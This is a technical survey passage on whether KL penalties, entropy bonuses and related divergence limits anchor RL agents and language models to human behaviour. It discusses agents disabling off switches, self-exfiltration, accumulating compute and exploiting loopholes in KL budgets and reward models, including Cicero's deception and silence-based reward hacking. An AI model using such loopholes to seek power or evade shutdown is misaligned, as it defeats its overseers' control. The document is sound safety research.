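*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often Cicero broke commitments over 24 new games, 20 of which it won. It broke a commitment to a human in 0.76% of its messages, while humans broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs. The detection method was rough, since only about half of the cases it flagged were genuine. Cicero was also less persuasive, succeeding in 10.9% of its attempts, compared with 21.1% when humans tried to persuade each other.

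Cicero won more often than people while deceiving and persuading them less. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute its success to tactics. In games between copies of Cicero, being able to communicate added at most about 0.2 supply centres, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. An anchored agent can therefore use a human method more effectively than people do without copying their whole mix of methods.

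Experiments in Diplomacy can't show whether anchoring prevents more drastic behaviour. The people in the training data were all trying to conquer territory, and the agents had no way to gain it outside the rules. An assistant whose reference policy comes from people doing routine work would start from a much lower rate of power-seeking and might have more unusual methods available.

### A KL term that points to the optimal policy

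*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) appears to make a stronger claim, that a KL term can itself give an agent a drive for power. The paper is theoretical and studies Self-AIXI, a variant of Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Self-AIXI avoids some of this planning by learning to predict its own actions.

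Let ζ be Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour and π* the policy that maximizes reward. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. Hayashi and Takahashi write an approximation of it, called variational empowerment, as

variational empowerment = −Σ KL(π*‖ζ) + I

where the sum runs over the coming steps and I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL term shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment, and that it may therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for reward.

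This KL term measures distance from the optimal policy and does not involve human behaviour. If gaining power is the best way to earn reward, moving ζ toward π* moves the agent toward gaining power. The result therefore gives no reason to think a human-imitation reference creates a drive for empowerment.

Even for Self-AIXI, the rule for choosing actions pulls toward π* only if λ, the weight on the KL term, is negative. λ is negative in one passage of the appendix but positive in the main text, and a positive λ makes the rule penalize actions that π* favours more than ζ does.

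It is also doubtful that a small KL term implies high empowerment. Suppose the delivery robot earns the most reward by driving to the dock, where the technician switches it off. Once it has learned this, ζ matches π* and the KL term is zero. But the robot can't influence anything while it is off, so I is zero from then on. Reducing the KL term to zero makes the approximation of empowerment accurate without making empowerment high.

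Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent that seeks empowerment directly and prefers a region with more control even when the immediate rewards are equal. That preference comes from the mutual information, so it is more like option-seeking under an entropy bonus than the effect of a KL penalty.

### Whether familiar forms are safer

Defenders of anchoring can reply that moving power-seeking into familiar forms is a safety gain. Auditors look for missing money, courts deal with fraud and bribery, and managers can turn down requests for larger budgets, but there may be nobody watching for a method that no person has used. Power from money or allies also usually depends on other people's consent, which they can withdraw.

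Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further for agents that only imitate. They reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. The basic case is that no person has ever taken total control of humanity, and few would let it die out if they did, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation. Adding a reward weakens this case because it gives the agent a reason to depart from what people do. In the debate over *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one commenter expects optimists to answer that such an agent could still keep human-like goals from its training on human data.

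Familiar behaviour can be hard to notice. None of the 82 people who played against Cicero in its first 40 games showed any sign during play of realizing it was an AI. When Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that an AI was taking part, the players became fairly good at identifying it. Their accuracy, on a 0-to-1 scale that accounts for both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Turner's example of an agent that keeps reserving slightly too much computing time is harder to spot, because "no individual decision is obviously driven by power-seeking".

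The more serious objection concerns scale. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that even "merely human-level" AI could become dangerous by quickly rivalling human civilization in population and resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI, unlike a single person, could run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. Such an AI might pay people to do tasks or secretly influence political leaders, as humans also do. Amodei expects that developers could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

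A KL penalty over a whole episode limits how far a single agent can go by familiar steps. Suppose total control requires 20 gains in a row, and a person in that position would make each one 5% of the time. The whole path has a divergence of 20 × ln 20 ≈ 60 nats, so it becomes attractive only when its reward exceeds about 60β. But success changes what counts as normal. A rich investor, for example, routinely makes large investments. If each gain after the first three has a reference probability of 50%, the total falls to about 21 nats.

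The penalty is weaker against many copies if the designers calculate it separately for each one. A million copies could then each make one ordinary gain, such as winning a favour or buying a few shares, and each would incur only a small penalty, even though no person could make all those gains at once. The designers could instead penalize the copies' combined behaviour, but they would need a reference for how a million people act in close coordination, and there are far fewer examples of that than of individuals at work.

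## How far a KL limit lets an agent depart from human behaviour

An agent with a small KL divergence from its reference policy may not behave much like people, though both sides of the dispute over anchoring assume it does. KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so it can stay small while one rare act becomes common. In addition, engineers measure the divergence from a model of people, and that model may give some probability to things no person would do.

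The first problem is easiest to see with a KL budget, a hard limit, in nats, on the total KL divergence from the reference over an episode.

### One-in-a-million events

Suppose the reference policy takes some drastic step, such as copying itself onto outside servers, in one episode in a million. Let p be this probability and x the agent's probability of doing the same. The agent uses the least budget if it changes nothing else, so that paths with the step keep their relative probabilities, and so do paths without it. The divergence is then the same as for a choice between two outcomes:

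KL = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) )

With p = 10⁻⁶ and x = 0.38, the first term is 0.38 × 12.8 = 4.9 and the second is −0.3, for a total of 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats therefore lets the agent take the step in 38% of episodes.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also stays within 4.6 nats of its reference, because it never multiplies a probability by more than 100, and ln 100 = 4.6. But the p/q limit allows the behaviour in at most one episode in 10,000. The table compares the two kinds of limit at other KL budgets, with q chosen so that ln(1/q) equals the budget.

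| Size of limit | Quantilizer, p = 10⁻⁶ | KL budget, p = 10⁻⁶ | KL budget, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.0003% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 4.6 nats | 0.01% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 76% | 52% |
| 20 nats | no limit | 100% | 97% |

The quantilizer has to respect its limit on every path, whereas the KL-limited agent only has to respect its limit on average. The agent can therefore multiply the probability of one event by 380,000, to 38%, as long as it behaves normally the rest of the time. Rarity gives little protection, because the highest probability the agent can reach is roughly the KL limit divided by ln(1/p), where p is the event's original probability. If the event were originally a thousand times rarer, the agent could still raise its probability to 25%.

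These figures are upper bounds, and an agent reaches them only if the step adds more reward than any other use of the KL budget. The extra reward can be small, because an agent gains nothing by leaving part of the budget unused. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the extra reward would have to approach 13.8β before the step became common.

### Between an average and a cap

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, showed that the two limits belong to one family. Her post, jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, uses a measure of difference between distributions that has an adjustable order, here called m:

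D_m(π‖π0) = 1/(m − 1) × ln Σ π(path)·( π(path)/π0(path) )^(m−1)

As m approaches 1, D_m becomes the KL divergence. As m goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to any path. Consider an agent that maximizes its expected score minus β·D_m. At m = 1 it is the usual KL agent, which weights each path by π0·exp(score/β). At m = ∞ it is a quantilizer whose q depends on β, the scores and the reference policy. Values of m between 1 and ∞ give agents between these two.

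For the one-in-a-million event, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Order m | Limit of 4.6 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4.7% |
| ∞ (quantilizer) | 0.01% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the order from 1 to 2, and lowering it below 1 makes matters worse. A commenter on the post pointed out that at order 0 an agent can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring option, keep a tiny probability on everything else the reference might do, and incur no penalty.

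A higher order can also keep an AI from solving problems by its own methods, as jessicata illustrates with Sudoku. Suppose an AI can solve a puzzle, but not in the way a person would. An imitator trained on people's attempts will rarely produce a correct grid, so a quantilizer based on it will rarely solve the puzzle either. With a finite order, the AI may solve it, but there is little guarantee that it does so as a person would. Similarly, a limit strict enough to stop an agent from gaining power in inhuman ways also stops it from doing useful work in inhuman ways.

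### People and a model of people

These calculations take the reference as given. In practice, the reference is a network trained to predict people, but safety depends on how far the agent diverges from the people themselves. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell examine the gap between the network and the people in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Training an imitator makes the KL divergence of people from the imitator small, and a KL budget keeps the divergence of the agent from the imitator small. Together, these don't guarantee that the agent is close to people, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

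Suppose people never disable the delivery robot's off switch, but the imitator assigns a 1% probability to doing so because its training data is limited. The imitator is still excellent by the standard used in training, since people diverge from it by only ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats. A robot allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 1 nat can disable the switch 36% of the time. Its divergence from the people it is supposed to resemble is then infinite, because they never disable the switch.

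### After something new happens

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper gives a reason to think that more data would not fix a 1% error. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by treating every computer program as a hypothesis about what comes next. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that have predicted people well.

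Let K(·) stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target value v below the most that the agent could achieve. The theorem states that some policy is worth more than v and diverges from the imitator, over the whole remaining episode, by at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

Here U is the agent's utility function, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. One bit is 0.693 nats.

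The proof pairs each program that the imitator considers as a model of people with a slightly longer one, which behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. Because E has never happened before, both programs have made the same predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight remains at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.

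Every program has a partner of this kind, so when E happens, the imitator assigns a weight of at least 2^−Δ to the hypothesis that people will now start maximizing U. An agent that maximizes U from then on diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, however long it continues. For example, if the descriptions totalled 30 bits, near-optimal behaviour for the rest of the episode would add at most 21 nats of KL divergence.

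The agent can copy the imitator, which uses none of its budget, and wait for a new event that it did nothing to cause. Even reaching step 1,000,000 for the first time counts, and that number has a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

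The theorem doesn't mention power. To conclude that a near-optimal agent will seek power, one must also assume that it can earn the maximum reward indefinitely only by taking control of its reward and preventing people from interfering, and that it is clever enough to realize this. Cohen and colleagues consider such a setting fairly plausible. If they are right, a human record with no such behaviour gives little protection. The imitator may have learned that people never seize control, but in a new situation it still assigns some probability to their doing so, and the agent can exploit that. The theorem adds less about lobbying and other ordinary ways of gaining power, because the imitator already gives those a substantial probability.

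It is uncertain how well this result describes real systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may give far less weight than 2^−Δ to the idea that people are about to become reward maximizers. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. The bound is also tight only if the utility function has a short description, as it does when the agent simply adds up the rewards it observes. A chatbot's reward may come from a separate network with billions of parameters, in which case K(U) could be enormous.

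They also show that total variation distance works much worse than KL divergence as a limit. It caps the total probability that an agent may move from some paths to others. A cap of 0.1 would let the agent take any action in 10% of episodes, including one that people never take. A KL limit would at least rule out actions to which the imitator gives zero probability. They prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed utility function, even if the imitator is perfect.

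### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second network scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy.

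The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good weight for it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They switched to a KL budget for the whole episode, which they raised gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

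The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the scoring network rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Silence takes up few tokens, so an agent could fit many of these rewards into an episode. The agent with a KL limit of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that switch, and the agent under it was silent only part of the time.

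Both agents used most of their KL budget in the first few exchanges. After several silences in a row, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no KL. The policy in the theorem also uses most of its KL when it switches to a simple behaviour, and almost none afterwards.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
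|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Although the agent was within 10 nats of the model, they infer that it was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text. This would be an example of KL divergence not satisfying the triangle inequality, but they did not measure how often such silences occur. Web text contains blank templates and broken transcripts, so the silences might be more common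 than they suppose.

The researchers then trained some of the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budget. Although this halved the average KL divergence per token, the teacher's empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation now came after the switch. A 10-nat agent over 256 tokens and a 20-nat agent over 512 both average about 0.04 nats per token, but the second gave empty replies more often. The researchers recommend that engineers monitor the total KL divergence.

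The experiment is indirect evidence about power-seeking. It shows that an agent can use a small KL budget to push a language model into a simple pattern that people would be unlikely to follow. But the pattern here was silence, and a teacher who stops talking gives up influence over the student. The experiment also didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general, since silence is simple whether or not it earns much reward.

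### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a pessimistic imitator, to close the loophole. It keeps every hypothesis about human behaviour that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it.

Suppose three hypotheses remain, under which the chance that a person would disable the off switch is 1%, 0.1% and zero. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest figure, zero, so no finite KL limit allows the robot to disable the switch. If the chance of an ordinary delivery under the same hypotheses is 95%, 90% and 93%, the imitator uses 90%. Its probabilities therefore add up to less than 1 whenever the hypotheses disagree, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person instead of acting.

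As long as the true description of people is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of people. By lowering the threshold for keeping hypotheses, designers can make it as likely as they want that the true description remains. A lower threshold can also lead to more disagreement among the hypotheses, and so to more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, and the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over an infinite future.

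The remedy protects only against acts that people never commit. If people take some drastic step even once in a million episodes, an agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can still take it in 38% of its episodes. Lobbying and alliance-building use as little of the budget as before.

The pessimistic imitator is also hard to use in practice, because someone has to be available to help it and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group could miss an important hypothesis.

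The agent would also be less capable than an unrestricted one. Readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong debated how serious this is. One wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour as well. The first answered that reward can be extrapolated further, because he would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps he would never have taken.

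Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some loss of capability is unavoidable. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe because its designers could not convey enough about what they want. Under those conditions random behaviour is harmless, because doing great damage takes competence. Constraining the agent by the right amount, for instance by limiting its KL divergence from a randomly initialized policy, both avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable. On this view, a KL budget must be large enough for the agent to be useful and small enough to prevent catastrophe.

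*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes a later proposal that uses no KL term. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn what the mentor knows.

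In the theorem about KL budgets, a simple new event gave the agent its opportunity, but here the same kind of event gives control to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative.

This agent cannot be computed exactly either, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. It could also build a successor without the same restrictions, and the mentor might be unable to stop it. The guarantee limits power-seeking only when it involves something new. Between interventions the agent maximizes reward, and the more often an event has happened, the weaker the protection against repeating it. If mentors often negotiate for larger budgets, nothing in the design discourages the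 agent from doing so much more often than they do.

### Rewards with heavy tails

An agent can also exploit a KL limit by pursuing a very rare event with an extremely high reward. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso analyse this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t, under the reference policy, shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average within that limit.

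For example, suppose the reference earns more than t with probability 1/t³, so it earns more than 1,000 once in a billion episodes. An agent that raises this probability to 1% adds about 15 to its average reward, and the two-outcome formula gives a divergence of 0.15 nats. If the agent instead raises the probability of earning more than a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, it also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a still higher threshold, the agent could get the same gain with even less divergence.

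This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding t were e^−t, adding 15 to the average in the same way would take about 15 nats, whatever reward level the agent aimed for. A KL penalty also fails when the tail is heavy, because the average of exp(R/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy.

Trading is a natural example because financial returns are heavy-tailed. An agent rewarded by profit could act like an ordinary trader in all but one episode in 100,000 and try for an enormous profit in that one. An auditor who sampled a few thousand episodes would probably see nothing wrong, but over a million episodes the agent would make about ten such attempts. Designers can prevent this by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

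Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. The researchers tested two of them on random text, and also tested the larger one on text written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it could have missed one with a higher score.

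Light-tailed errors in the reward model don't guarantee that a KL penalty is safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty increases true utility without limit if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of utility, but they think independence fails in practice. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality and are large only for mediocre answers. The highest-scoring answers are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for score doesn't improve quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF succeeds.

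Replacing the KL limit with a limit on a higher-order Rényi divergence helps when rewards have heavy tails. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats for an agent aiming for rewards above 1,000 and 18.4 nats for one aiming for a million, so pursuing rarer rewards uses more of the budget instead of less. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proves that Rényi limits keep the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards for which KL limits don't. In the paper's experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher orders also kept the learned reward closer to the intended one.

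Another approach is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested a reward model trained to give low scores under uncertainty. It found that policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic model, policies did better without the penalty, although they ended up far from the reference. The size of the divergence therefore does not always show whether a policy behaves well.

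### Penalizing where the agent ends up

An agent can also gain power through many small departures from what people do. For example, a human operator managing a reserve of computing time might be equally likely to add or release a unit at each step. An agent that instead adds a unit 55% of the time diverges from the human by only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the agent has gained 100 units on average, an amount that human operators reach in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

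A budget for the whole episode would count all 5 nats, but a penalty averaged over steps counts only 0.005. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose applying the penalty to the agent's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Their example is a simulated insulin pump with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

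They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the reference's, averaged over the agent's occupancy, minus 1. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²). Where the agent visits a state e^d times as often as the reference, the KL penalty is roughly proportional to d, whereas the chi-squared penalty is proportional to e^d.

The argument for this penalty assumes that the reward given to the agent, called the proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy meets. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

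gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

for any agent that stays within states and actions the reference sometimes visits. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has improved on the reference by the true standard, whatever the true reward is. They also show that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

The next table gives the true reward (higher is better) in their five test environments. All the trained agents except those in the last column learned from a flawed proxy.

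| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
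| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy showed the clearest benefit in the insulin pump experiment, where it came close to the performance of training on the true reward, while a KL penalty on actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. For the language model, where action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, the difference between KL and chi-squared is within the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ once language models work over many turns or use tools. Measuring occupancy is harder than comparing action probabilities because it requires a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's states from the reference policy's.

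Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favourable reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting objective also contains a chi-squared penalty, and agents trained on it had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues across several environments. Neither method gives any guarantee in states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

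None of these environments tested for power-seeking, but the formulas indicate how a chi-squared penalty would affect it. The reference policy described earlier lobbies in 5% of episodes and copies itself onto outside servers in one in a million. Raising lobbying to 74% gives a KL divergence of 1.7 nats, while raising copying to 74% gives 9.7 nats, about six times as much. The square root of the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues penalize, is 3.2 for lobbying and 740 for copying, a factor of more than 200. This stronger penalty makes copying far less attractive, but the penalty on lobbying stays low enough that the agent could still do it. A penalty that also covers the states the agent reaches can discourage lobbying too, but only once the agent holds a larger budget than people in its position usually do.

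## Entropy and KL terms in language-model training

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty affects a language model's incentives only if developers include it in training. Whether it creates a long-run incentive also depends on whether later bonuses or penalties count towards earlier choices. Developers differ on both points, and many recent training recipes include neither term.

### Replacing the KL penalty in RLHF

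Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and left the rest of RLHF much as it was. They trained two models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarize Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR. One model had 1 billion parameters and the other 2.8 billion. If r(x,y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, the runs with a KL penalty maximized the average of

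r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) )

and the runs with an entropy bonus maximized the average of

r(x,y) − (β/|y|) ln π(y|x)

where |y| is the length of the summary in tokens. The second formula has no reference policy. Its last term is larger for less probable summaries, which on average rewards entropy per token.

SimPO gave some reason to expect this to work. It is a successful training method that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons without a reference policy, and Çağatan and Akgün derived it from an entropy-regularized objective with the same division by length. They wanted to know whether the objective would also work online, where the model keeps writing new summaries for the reward model to score.

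GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised baseline won 30–35% of these comparisons, and well-tuned training with a KL penalty raised this to 50–55%. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, the 1B model with an entropy bonus exploited the reward model at every bonus weight tested. At 10⁻⁷ it did well, but it won about 50% of comparisons even with the entropy weight set to zero, so the improvement seems to come from the lower learning rate rather than the bonus.

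The 2.8B model did worse, and no entropy run beat the supervised baseline, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Training with a KL penalty still worked at 10⁻⁶. Çağatan and Akgün also cut the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the model still exploited the reward model. The entropy bonus rose during training in failed runs and fell or held steady in good ones.

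A KL penalty didn't guarantee success either. Of two KL runs that differed only in β, one achieved a high win rate and the other exploited the reward model. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it worked for the 1B model at 10⁻⁶ but was unstable for the larger one.

The experiment measures how well a regularizer stops a model from exploiting errors in its reward model. It provides no direct evidence about power-seeking, because a model that writes one short summary has no resources to gain and no shutdown to avoid. Dividing the bonus by length also removes much of the incentive to keep paths open. At 2 nats per token, a 100-token summary gets the same bonus as a 20-token one. Without the division, its bonus would be five times as large.

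### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

Engineers can subtract a KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Lambert describes subtracting it from the reward as the traditional choice with PPO and adding it to the loss as standard with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

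When the KL penalty is part of the reward, training can account for future penalties. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the recursion derived earlier for a KL agent to value partial answers, so a token gets less credit if it leads to large penalties later.

With the penalty in the loss, this connection disappears. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the weight that training should give to the token at position i if the aim is to penalize KL over the whole answer:

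A − β Σ ln( π(aⱼ|sⱼ)/π0(aⱼ|sⱼ) ), summed over all j ≥ i

Here A is the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the others in its group. A loss term includes only the effect at position i, even though the choice there determines which later states the model reaches.

The earlier example of a clerk who could become treasurer shows the effect of this omission. With the KL penalty in the reward, the agent became treasurer 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the reference. If the exact KL divergence is in the loss instead, the agent compares only the task reward it can expect in each position, 3.93β as treasurer and 0.21β as clerk, and becomes treasurer 46% of the time. The penalty still restrains the agent within each position, so the agent still earns more where the reference is more permissive. But the penalty for departing from the reference after the promotion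 no longer reduces the agent's incentive to become treasurer.

Placement matters more for an entropy term, because a term that appears only in the update, as in SACLite, gives no credit for reaching states with more options. Reasoning models usually get their entropy bonus this way. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, writes it as a separate term alongside the policy objective. Çağatan and Akgün put theirs in the reward, where it can affect the credit given to earlier tokens.

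The way engineers estimate the KL divergence can also change what they penalize. They can't sum over every possible answer, so they estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Two common estimators are

k1 = ln(π/π0)  and  k3 = π0/π − 1 − ln(π0/π)

Both estimators average to the correct KL divergence, but they can push the model in different directions during training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested them on mathematics with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

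| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable; follows the intended KL gradient | Often unstable; exerts no KL pressure on average |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable; penalizes KL in the opposite direction |

GRPO commonly uses the k3 estimator in the loss. On average, this minimizes KL(π0‖π) at each token instead of KL(π‖π0). The reversed divergence is large when the model stops doing something the reference does, but it hardly increases when the model starts doing something the reference almost never does.

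Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million act to 38% in a single choice gives an intended divergence of 4.6 nats, as in the earlier example. The reversed divergence is 0.48 nats, and it would be the same for a one-in-a-billion act. If the act earns 4β more than any alternative, the best policy chooses it 0.0055% of the time under the intended penalty and 75% of the time under the reversed one. A training run may never reach that optimum, because the model has to sample the act before it can learn from it. Still, the "KL penalty" reported in a paper may be a term that does little to discourage drastic behaviour that people never show.

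The intended version also performed better in Shah and colleagues' tests. At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave the 7B model a relative improvement of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training domain.

Yao and colleagues, however, found that GRPO collapsed at all three model sizes when they put KL in the reward. They attribute this to GRPO's division of rewards by their spread within the group. If every answer is correct, for instance, only the KL penalties differ, and the division magnifies tiny differences. Shah and colleagues' main experiments used a method that subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the spread.

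To fix this, Yao and colleagues add the future KL terms after the division. With this change, their 30-billion-parameter model found a correct answer within 16 attempts 63.9% of the time on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 51.3% with KL in the loss and 53.1% with no KL term. On the same problems, their 4-billion-parameter model did better with KL in the loss, at 46.5% against 41.1%.

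### Counting paths through text

Counting paths gives strange results for text. Suppose a model has 100,000 ordinary tokens and an end marker, which corresponds to the robot's dock. With room for two more tokens, it has about 10 billion ways to continue and one way to stop. If its value estimates included an entropy bonus and it had no task reward, it would stop at that point about once in 10 billion times and would almost always fill the available space with random tokens.

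This is option-seeking, but it is a poor way to gain power, because nearly all of the options are gibberish that persuades nobody and does nothing useful when run as code.

A task reward has to be large to overcome this. Suppose each position in a 500-token answer has three sensible continuations. There are then 3⁵⁰⁰ sensible answers among 100,000⁵⁰⁰ strings of that length, and a sensible answer must earn

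500 × α ln(100,000/3) = 5,207α

more than gibberish for the two groups to be equally likely. If a sensible answer earns 1 and gibberish earns 0, α has to be below about 0.0002. For a 32-token answer, 0.003 would do.

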